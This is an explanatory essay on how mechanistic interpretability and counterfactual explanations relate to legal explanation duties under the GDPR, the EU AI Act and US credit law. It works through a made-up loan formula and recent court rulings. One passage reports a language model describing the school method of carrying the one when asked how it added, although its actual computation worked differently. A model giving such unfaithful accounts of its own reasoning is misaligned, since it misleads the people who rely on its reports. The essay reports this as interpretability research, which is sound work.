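# Can Mechanistic Interpretability Answer the Questions That Courts and Regulators Ask About AI Decisions?

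## Why-questions, and two ways to explain a model's decision

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A neural network is a program that learns from examples how to turn inputs into outputs. Many researchers work on mechanistic interpretability because they worry about the safety of advanced AI. Banks, employers and public authorities have a more everyday reason to be interested, because they use machine-learning models to help make decisions about people, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act require them, in some cases, to explain the result. The best-known technical method is the counterfactual explanation, which states a change to the input that would have changed the model's output ("with a higher income you would have got the loan"). Producing one does not require examining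 the model's internal computation. Mechanistic interpretability offers a different kind of explanation, and whether it is useful to a court depends first on what people want to know when they ask why a decision was made.

Take a made-up bank that scores every loan application with one formula:

score = 0.5 × income − debt

Both amounts are in thousands of euros, and the bank refuses anyone who scores below 10. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 8 scores 15 − 8 = 7, so the bank refuses the application. The applicant asks, "Why was I refused?"

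The formula is short and fully visible, but the applicant's question could still mean several things. The applicant may want to know why the bank refused the loan rather than approving it. The answer is then that the score fell 3 points short, and that a debt of 5 or an income of 36 would have made up the difference. Or suppose a neighbour with the same income and a debt of 4 scored 11 and got the loan, and the applicant wants to know why the bank treated them differently. Income is then no part of the answer, since both earn 30, and the applicant's extra 4,000 euros of debt explains the different outcomes. Or the applicant may doubt that the rule is legal and want to know why the bank used it rather than a lawful one. Arithmetic can't answer that, because the score is 7 whether or not the formula is legal.

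*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, surveys more than 250 papers on how people explain things to each other. Perhaps its most important finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) separates two forms of the question. "Why refused rather than approved?" compares what happened with something that did not happen. "Why refused, when my neighbour was approved?" compares two things that both happened, in different cases. For both, Miller starts from the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule that an explanation should cite a cause of one outcome that has no counterpart in the history of the other. If an image classifier labels a bird a crow and someone asks why not a magpie, mentioning the beak and feathers doesn't help, because magpies have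 them too. The rule also keeps answers short, because the explainer can skip everything the two cases share.

### The parts of a why-question

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen writes a why-question as a triple ⟨P, X, R⟩ whose parts fix its meaning. P is the topic, which for the applicant is the refusal. X is the contrast class, the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve, and "because he was hungry" answers only the second question. R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as an answer, such as an event that led up to the topic, a motive, or a function. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a true statement that bears the relation R to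 P and X.

The relevance relation matters most for machines, and van Fraassen illustrates it with a story. A father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is true, but most people would call it cheeky, because the father wanted to hear something like "we're expecting company". In a second version, the two are rewiring the house when the light comes on unexpectedly, and the father fears he has caused a short circuit that bypasses the switch. He asks in the same words, but this time the son's answer about the switch is what he needs to hear.

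Experts who investigate the same event can disagree in this way without any of them being wrong. Van Fraassen borrows an example about a road death from the philosopher of science N. R. Hanson. The physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, the barrister to the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes and the town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen argues that we cannot simply add these explanations together, because the planner holds the car fixed and imagines a different street, while the carriage-builder holds the street fixed and imagines better brakes. He also denies that an all-knowing being would have a complete explanation of anything. It would have the information to answer any why-question, but that information is not an explanation until there is a question for it to answer. Likewise, a printout of every number inside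 a bank's model contains information about a decision but does not explain it until someone asks a specific question.

A why-question also presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives to it are false, and that at least one relevant fact exists. "Why did the bank use this rule rather than a lawful one?" presupposes that the rule was unlawful. If the rule was lawful, the question has no answer, and the right response is to correct the assumption. The applicant usually can't know whether the rule was lawful. They first need to learn which rule the bank applied, and only then can they tell whether any why-question remains.

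Miller reports Temple's objection that the contrast adds nothing, because "why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "why P and not Q?". Lipton replied that explaining a conjunction means explaining both halves in full, which is more than the asker wants. The example of the two neighbours supports Lipton. A full account of both decisions would have to include both incomes, both debts and the pass mark, but the cases differ only in debt.

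A more troublesome complaint, recorded in *Explanation from Specification* (2020), is that van Fraassen never specified what counts as a relevance relation. Between friends this hardly matters, since the asker's interests settle what is relevant, but in a dispute the party giving the answer has interests too. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) gives the example of a bank loan applicant who would have received the loan, at the same salary, if they had been white. An answer that mentioned only salary could resolve the applicant's puzzlement and still mislead, so the paper adds a fairness condition under which the bank would have to disclose the role of race too. Van Fraassen's analysis shows where a choice has to be made but leaves open who makes it, and between a bank and its customer, the law settles much of that.

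### What a neural network computes

The bank's formula contains two fixed numbers, 0.5 for income and −1 for debt. A neural network does the same kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), a podcast episode from the legal publication Lawfare, Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes how a chatbot works. The program turns each word into a list of numbers and sends the lists through many simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some of the numbers, adds, multiplies, applies a threshold and passes on a new number. The final output is a score for every word that might come next. A credit network would take in income, debt and perhaps hundreds of other entries, and produce a single score.

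Training, rather than an engineer, sets the numbers that a network multiplies by, adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. The network's owner can print every one of these numbers, so "black box" is a slightly misleading name, but nobody wrote down what the numbers are for.

A behavioural test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For the made-up bank, that means sending in application files and recording what comes back. If the tester sees the scores and knows that the rule is a weighted sum of income and debt, perhaps plus a constant, three well-chosen files are enough to work out the whole formula. Nobody has a comparable method for a large network. Testers try a finite set of inputs, and even identical outputs don't show how a model computed them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that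 two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways, one by a sound method and the other by a brittle shortcut.

Two models that match in every test so far may still differ on other files, or they may differ only in the steps they use. Suppose a second bank uses the same formula but takes off 5 points for anyone who lives on one particular street. The two banks look identical if no test file comes from that street, but one more file could reveal the difference. Now suppose a third bank computes 0.5 × (income − debt) − 0.5 × debt. The applicant's score is now 11 − 4, which is still 7, and this formula agrees with the original on every possible file, so no behavioural test can tell them apart. An applicant probably wouldn't care which of these two formulas the bank used, but would want to know about the street penalty.

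### What a circuit-level account adds

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a set of components in a network, together with the connections that carry information between them, that jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. The components may be neurons, larger blocks, or "features", which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a recognisable concept. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more practical definition, in which a circuit is a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. The paper's main task is copying. The model is given A B C D, some other text, and then A B C again, and has to produce D. A circuit for copying is a small part of the network that can do this nearly as well as the whole network.

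A circuit-level account of an output identifies the internal components responsible and what each one does. For the loan, it would list an income component that contributed 15, a debt component that contributed −8, and a step that adds them up. Anyone can read this off the made-up bank's formula, but researchers have to establish it by experiment in a trained network. They mostly use two kinds of experiment.

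Ablation means removing or overwriting an internal component to see how the output changes. Setting the debt component to zero raises the applicant's score from 7 to 15, which turns the refusal into an approval. Batson describes an ablation on a real language model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the researchers found that a feature for that word was already active before the new line began. When they switched the feature off, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

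Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another to test what that value causes. Researchers could run the bank's model on the applicant and on the neighbour, then run it on the applicant again with the neighbour's debt component (−4) pasted in. The score becomes 11 and the bank approves. Pasting in the neighbour's income component instead doesn't change the score, because that component was 15 in both runs. Researchers can also paste the applicant's debt component into the neighbour's run, which lowers the neighbour's score to 7.

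Each of these experiments makes a comparison that is easy to overlook. Setting the debt component to zero compares the applicant with somebody who owes nothing. Many researchers instead replace a component with its average value, and if the bank's average customer owes 6, the applicant's score only rises to 9 and the refusal stands. The debt was therefore necessary for the refusal when compared with no debt, but not when compared with average debt. Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value may change which circuit a researcher recovers from the same model on the same task. In the terms of Miller's survey, ablation seems best suited to how-questions, which ask for the causes whose removal would have prevented an event. Patching comes closer to answering a why-question, provided the second run represents the alternative the asker had in mind.

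A model's own explanation of a decision may not describe how it made that decision. When Batson's team studied how a model adds numbers, they found several parallel paths inside it, one producing the last digit and others estimating the rough size of the total. But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The sum was right and the description was plausible, but the description had low faithfulness, the field's term for how closely an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. Batson makes a similar distinction between a commentator who blames a missed tennis shot on distraction and an account of what the player's knee and muscles did. The commentator's explanation has to make sense to the audience, but it need not be causally correct.

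An applicant with a refusal letter wants to know why one decision was made. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the concern of earlier interpretability research, whereas mechanistic interpretability studies how a network solves a whole class of problems. That gap has narrowed, because some researchers now trace the circuit behind a single output, work that Barez and colleagues discuss alongside the search for circuits behind general abilities. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes that lawmakers largely framed their explanation rules around systems and decisions, not around a readable record of a model's internal reasoning. A true account of the mechanism may therefore answer a question that nobody in the legal process asked. But it may also be the only honest answer to a question that somebody did ask, for example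 when an applicant suspects a hidden penalty of a kind that no tester has thought to try. Which of these applies depends on what applicants, auditors and judges have a right to ask.

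## What courts and regulators ask

Lawyers argued for years over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Recital 71 gives the example of an online credit application that is refused automatically. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their point of view and contest the decision.

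Articles 13, 14 and 15 require the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to disclose that automated decision-making exists and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of that decision-making for the person. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when the person asks. A bank that describes its scoring method to a new customer under Article 13 does so before it makes a decision, so the description can't explain a refusal. Only Recital 71 mentions "an explanation of the decision reached", and recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties.

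In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi concluded from this that the GDPR gives people a right to general information about how a system works, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year that information is "meaningful" only if it helps the recipient use their rights, and that a good enough account of a system will usually explain its individual outputs too. On the narrow reading, it might be enough for the made-up bank to say "we weigh your income against your debts", while on the wider one the refused applicant could expect to learn why they fell short.

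The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the final authority on the meaning of EU law, settled most of this in two cases about credit scores.

### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies banks and shops with scores for how likely a person is to pay. It matches each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as that group did. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) arose after a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ because SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method. It refused to disclose which elements went into the calculation or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and said that its business customers made the decisions.

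The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The judges noticed that she could be left without an explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank of why she didn't get the loan. If only the bank counts as making a decision, SCHUFA has no duty under Article 15 to explain its logic. The bank would have that duty but couldn't fulfil it, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

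The CJEU closed the gap by treating the calculation of the score as itself an automated decision, provided that a third party "draws strongly" on the score when it makes, carries out or ends a contract (quoted by the legal news site National Law Review). A 2023 post on the law blog Verfassungsblog points out that much depends on the facts. The Wiesbaden court had told the CJEU that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. If a lender only glances at a score along with other documents, the score may not count as a decision, and then the right to an explanation doesn't arise either.

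### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after the SCHUFA ruling had established who must provide one. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from adding anything to what it had already told CK.

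What it had told her was odd. The agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed that CK had very good credit standing. The profiling that the phone company relied on had come to the opposite result. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency had broken the law, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to hand over. The expert's list contained

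- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The agency was also to supply a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Viennese judges asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitles a person to that much information.

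The CJEU started from the wording of the GDPR, whose Czech and Polish versions use words for "logic" that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the judges combined the two. They then considered the purpose of the right. People can't contest a decision, or comment on it usefully, without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15 therefore gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The controller must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if the system is complex.

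Under paragraph 59, a controller doesn't satisfy the duty by sending a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Much of the Viennese expert's list would fail this test if the agency just sent it to CK. A printout of a neural network's numbers would also fail, and a full circuit diagram very probably would too. But the paragraph concerns what an affected person receives, so it doesn't prevent a controller from studying the formula or the circuit to write a short explanation, or a court from examining either.

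In paragraph 62, the CJEU suggested that the Viennese court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges don't call it one, and the made-up bank could comply by sending a one-line letter about the applicant's debt. The suggestion is cautious, since the CJEU addressed it to one court about one kind of profiling and left that court to decide.

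Three paragraphs later, the CJEU held that "meaningful information about the logic involved" includes an explanation of the difference between CK's two results. The agency had shown her a good one, and the phone company had used a bad one. Like the applicant who asked about the neighbour, CK is comparing two real results, so she needs to know what the agency did differently the second time. A letter telling her that a higher income would have improved the bad score would not explain that.

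In the English version of the judgment, the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. The CJEU's accompanying press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), isn't binding, but it adds "and how they have been used". The addition matters because a list of inputs doesn't show what a model does with them.

The CJEU rejected trade secrecy as a general excuse for withholding an explanation. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that normally excluded access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Viennese court had asked whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can tell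 from it whether it is accurate. The CJEU answered by repeating that the controller must explain what it "actually applied", but it gave CK no way to verify the explanation herself, a noticeable omission in a case that began with an explanation at odds with the facts.

### What SCHUFA has to explain

Lower courts began to issue orders based on these principles. In April 2025 a regional court in Bavaria, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that a credit agency must explain which inputs affect a score, how they affect it and how much weight each has, and that general remarks about the basis of the calculation are not enough. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, its highest civil court, ruled on four similar claims against SCHUFA.

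The claimants had received letters from SCHUFA in 2023. Each contained a table of the scores that SCHUFA had sent to businesses over the previous twelve months, with a risk rating for each type of data. According to Rijo (2026), *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, these types included past payment defaults, credit activity in the last year, length of credit history and general data such as date of birth and gender. The lawyer Clemens Pfitzer's account of the case, Pfitzer (2026), *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, reports that one male claimant's probability of meeting his obligations varied between 2.13% and 22.43% in enquiries from the same bank, and that his letter contained no explanation for the variation.

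The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to reveal how it weighted the criteria that most influenced the scores and to explain how informative the scores were. SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court of Justice set aside the orders in all four cases and sent the cases back to Dresden, but its reasons were much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result.

The Federal Court of Justice held that the Dresden judges were wrong to treat actual harm to the claimant as irrelevant to whether SCHUFA had to explain a score. It reasoned that the right to an explanation depends on a decision that significantly affects the person, and that a score has that effect only when a third party relies on it substantially in deciding about a contract. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it shows only to the person concerned. If that is true, nobody uses the base score to make a decision, and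 SCHUFA need not explain it under this rule.

Claimants can't see how a bank makes its lending decisions, so proving that a score was decisive seems impossible. The Federal Court of Justice therefore created a presumption. If a claimant shows that SCHUFA sent a score to a business and that the business, or a company connected with it, made an adverse decision at around the same time, the court presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. The court expressly disagreed with six higher regional courts that had demanded more from claimants. It was also not persuaded by the argument that banks must assess creditworthiness themselves, because that legal duty doesn't show how much weight the score carries in practice.

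Pfitzer reports that when a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain which criteria it used to grade each type of data and how it weighed the types against each other. A list of data types with grades from "++" to "–" is not enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores. The court repeated that SCHUFA does not have to give anyone a complex formula or an account of every step, but it rejected the general objection that the required explanations would reveal a trade secret.

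The claimants also wanted to know how informative their scores were, but the court held that the GDPR gives them no right to that information. The right of access lets people ask how SCHUFA used their data, but it does not entitle them to evidence that the scoring model is scientifically sound.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the lawyer Beata Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that people now get an explanation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. In her view, this turns a right to understand and control how companies assess people into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. She describes the effect fairly, but another court has read the law the same way. In June 2026 Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, overturned a ruling against a credit agency. The lower court had found only that a mail-order company looked up a man's score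 in 2019 and that such a score could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that there must be an actual decision. Article 15 of the GDPR ties the right to an explanation to automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, so Hubrig's complaint seems to be as much about the GDPR as about the judges.

In van Fraassen's terms, both courts insist that "Why was I refused?" needs a true topic.

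The duty to explain weights is easy to apply to a formula like the made-up bank's, in which every euro of debt counts the same for everybody. If the bank instead counted debt double for applicants under 25, a single weight for debt would be wrong for one of the two age groups. In a neural network, the influence of one input may depend on hundreds of others, and a table of average weights might describe nobody's case correctly. The Federal Court of Justice was ruling on SCHUFA's statistical procedure and didn't need to solve this problem, but a lender that uses a neural network will have to.

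Germany changed its law on scoring when section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act took effect on 20 November 2026. *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), published by the conference of Germany's data protection authorities (the Datenschutzkonferenz), explains that the section creates a further exception to the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR, and that scoring outside Article 22 still needs a legal basis under the GDPR's general rules. The duty to explain applies even where scoring is permitted, since the Federal Court of Justice held that the right to information about an automated decision doesn't depend on whether the decision was lawful.

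### Four different askers in the AI Act

The GDPR gives its right of explanation to the person whose data an organisation processed. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers several other parties with their own questions, including providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness.

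Under Article 13, a provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions with information on accuracy, foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. For example, a bank that buys a scoring system wants to know what a score of 7 means and how far to trust it. These questions are about the system in general, and the bank usually asks them before it has a particular applicant to assess. The instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which leaves room for systems that have little such ability.

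Article 14 concerns the human overseer, such as a loan officer deciding whether to follow a score. The provider must build the system so that this person can understand its capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly and override it. The overseer must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. To do this job, the overseer needs to know whether a particular output is sound or a mistake. A counterfactual explanation is of limited help, because knowing that the applicant would have passed with less debt doesn't tell the officer whether the model was right to count the debt as it did.

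Authorities ask for more, and Annex IV lists the technical documentation that a provider must keep for them. Under point 2, the provider must describe the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. It must also document the training data and the tests, including how it measured accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects, and include dated and signed test reports. Under these requirements, authorities are entitled to ask whether the method is any good, a question that the German court declined to consider.

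These documents can be complete even if no one has explained what happens inside the trained network. An engineer can state truthfully that a model optimises the accuracy of default predictions and has 40 million parameters, and still not know why it refused a particular applicant. Under Article 74, an authority may also demand the source code of a high-risk system, but only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the provider's data and documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The code that runs a network is usually short, and the network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers learned in training, so having the source code does not amount to understanding the trained model.

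Under Article 86, a person who suffers a significant adverse decision may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer based on output from most of the listed high-risk systems. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. Suppose a recruiter reads an AI system's ranking of candidates, thinks about it and rejects the candidate in fortieth place. The candidate may have no claim under the GDPR, because a human decided, but could ask under Article 86 what part the ranking played. The deployer might answer that it interviewed only the top ten, which requires no knowledge of the model. Explaining why the candidate came fortieth would require some, and the wording doesn't make clear how much of the system's workings "the main elements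 of the decision" cover. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so in a case like OQ's the GDPR would take precedence.

The rules for high-risk systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amends the Act, moved that date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The delay that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 covered the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14 and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so under the proposal's wording it would have kept its original date, while the classification it depends on would have started later. A deployer who receives a request before December 2027 could therefore reasonably argue that no system yet counts as high-risk, and a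 claimant could reply that the list of uses is already in the Act.

### Credit refusals in Europe and the United States

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds specific rights for borrowers to these general laws. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data may request human intervention from the lender. This includes the right to "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may also give their own view and ask for a review. The rules apply from 20 November 2026 and cover "buy now, pay later" offers, according to *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026) from the German business portal Mittelstand Cafe.

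The word "involves" makes this right much easier to use than Article 22, because the applicant doesn't need to show that the processing was the sole basis of the decision or that a score was decisive. But the duty to explain falls on the lender. If the lender bought the score from an agency, it may not know how the agency calculated it, which is the problem the Wiesbaden judges described in OQ's case. The lender would be wise to get the explanation from the agency along with the score.

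American lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must relate to factors the lender actually scored, that the lender may not leave out a principal reason, and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

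The commentary accepts several methods a lender can use to pick the principal reasons for a refusal from a score, and it describes two. The first compares the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The second makes the same comparison with the average of all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

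The made-up applicant received 15 points for income and −8 for debt. If applicants who only just pass earn 32 and owe 5 on average, they get 16 points for income and −5 for debt. The applicant is 1 point behind them on income and 3 behind on debt, so the main reason is too much debt. If all applicants earn 40 and owe 6 on average, they get 20 and −6. The applicant is 5 points behind this group on income and 2 behind on debt, so the main reason becomes too little income. Both letters would be honest, but the lender has chosen the contrast class for the applicant, probably without telling them.

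The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender can't tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form when the real reason is something else. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The circulars are guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without changing the regulation, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice. A lender's duty to give specific reasons comes from Regulation B itself.

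### Five types of question

This law is most developed for refusals, but courts and authorities also face other questions about AI systems. In equality cases, courts ask whether somebody was worse off because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Copyright disputes may depend on whether a model contains a protected work. After a serious incident, a provider must investigate and report to the authorities under Article 73 of the AI Act.

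| Question type | Who asks | Contrast | What counts as an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual refusal | Applicant | Refused rather than approved, or this score rather than another | EU: the data used and how the controller rated and weighed them, perhaps with a change that would have altered the result. US: the specific principal reasons |
| Discrimination | Applicant, authority or court | This person or group rather than a comparable one | Evidence of different treatment or different outcomes, under the tests of equality law |
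| Content of the model | Rights holder, authority or court | The model contains the item rather than merely producing something similar | Depends on the law involved; for AI Act compliance, documents and tests come before source code |
| Cause of an incident | Authority or injured person | Harm rather than normal operation | An investigation that establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one |
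| Reliability of the system | Deployer, human overseer or authority | Good enough for its purpose rather than not | Accuracy figures, known limitations and signed test reports |

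## The view that the model can stay unopened

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that the normal way to explain an automated decision should be to tell people how a change in their data would have changed the result. The CJEU suggested this kind of explanation more than seven years later. In the paper's example, a lender rejects an applicant who earns £30,000 and says that £45,000 would have been enough. The paper proposed that companies give such explanations to anyone who asked, whether the decision was good or bad for the person and whether or not a human had played some part in it.

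They argue that a person affected by a decision may want to understand it, contest it or get a better one next time, and that none of these aims depends on knowing the model's internal logic. Suppose the made-up bank tells its applicant that a debt of 5,000 euros instead of 8,000 would have been low enough. If the applicant paid off 3,000 euros last month, they now know which entry in the bank's file to dispute. The GDPR gives people a right to correct inaccurate data, but that right is hard to use when a company holds tens of thousands of entries and doesn't say which one mattered. If the file is correct, the applicant at least knows what to do before applying again.

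Whether the applicant now understands the refusal is more debatable. Wachter and colleagues borrow an idea from the theory of knowledge, that q explains why someone believes p if they would stop believing p once q was no longer true. If somebody trusts a person for being a Capricorn, the star sign explains the trust, even though it has nothing to do with whether the person deserves it. The letter about debt likewise explains the bank's score without claiming that debt makes people default.

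Another argument is practical. Networks already had more than ten million parameters in 2017, and people can hold about seven items in mind at once, so a law requiring an explanation of the internals that a layperson could understand might prohibit many standard models. A counterfactual fits in one sentence and reveals little about the algorithm.

Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, reached a similar view by looking at what American law expects of human decision-makers. When the law requires an explanation varies a lot. A judge must explain a criminal sentence, for example, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. What an explanation has to contain varies much less. It should answer at least one of these questions:

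- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases get different decisions, or two different cases the same one?

All of these are about how inputs relate to an output. Doshi-Velez and colleagues see no more reason to ask for the flow of bits through a computer than to ask a judge for a record of the signals in their neurons. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator can run the model again with only the race changed. If the result changes, and race should have played no part, Doshi-Velez and colleagues consider that a legally sufficient explanation. The company may want to know whether bad data or a bad algorithm was to blame, but the legal explanation doesn't require it. This test is easier to run on a model than on a loan officer, who can't decide the same case again with no memory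 of the first time. Neither a list of factors nor a circuit is enough by itself to justify a decision.

### The smallest change that would have been enough

An income of a million would also have got the applicant the loan, but that would be a silly thing to put in a letter. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that produces the desired result. They choose the imagined file x′ that minimises

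λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the applicant's real file, f is the model and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The squared term is a penalty for missing that score, and λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. The distance d(x, x′) measures how far the imagined file is from the real one.

Measuring the distance is the difficult part, because there is no natural way to compare a thousand euros of income with a year in the same job. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature varies among the people in the data, and add up the results. If five customers earn 20, 28, 40, 52 and 90, the median is 40. Their distances from it are 20, 12, 0, 12 and 50, and the median of those distances is 12, which is the median absolute deviation. It would still be 12 if the top earner made 900 instead of 90, so a few extreme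 customers can't distort it.

The made-up applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 8, which give a score of 7, and needs a score of 10. The table compares three changes, each just enough to raise the score to 10, for two sets of deviations.

| Change | New score | Distance if deviations are 12 (income) and 2 (debt) | Distance if deviations are 3 (income) and 6 (debt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income rises to 36 | 18 − 8 = 10 | 6/12 = 0.5 | 6/3 = 2 |
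| Debt falls to 5 | 15 − 5 = 10 | 3/2 = 1.5 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Income rises to 32 and debt falls to 6 | 16 − 6 = 10 | 2/12 + 2/2 ≈ 1.17 | 2/3 + 2/6 = 1 |

With deviations of 12 and 2, the nearest change is the higher income, and the bank writes that the applicant earned too little. With deviations of 3 and 6, the nearest change is the lower debt, and the bank writes that the applicant owed too much. The applicant, the formula and the pass mark are the same in both cases. Changing both features is never the nearest option here, because adding up distances without squaring them favours changing few features, which also shortens the letter. If the bank squared the two changes without weighting them, a combined change would be nearest, and the bank would recommend an income of 31.2 and a debt of 5.6.

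The search gets closer to its answer as λ rises. With deviations of 12 and 2 and λ at 0.01, it changes nothing in the file, because the penalty for missing the target is smaller than the penalty for any change. With λ at 1, it stops at an income of about 35.83, which gives a score of 9.92, so the applicant would be refused again. With λ at 10, it reaches 35.98. A bank would be wise to test the rounded figure before putting it in a letter.

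The lender chooses the distance measure, which serves as van Fraassen's relevance relation. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two competing lenders. In one lender's data, an extra year in the same job is equivalent to $5,000 of additional income, and in the other's, to $10,000. The lenders may therefore give the same person different explanations, and neither scale reflects how hard it would be for that person to get a raise or stay another year.

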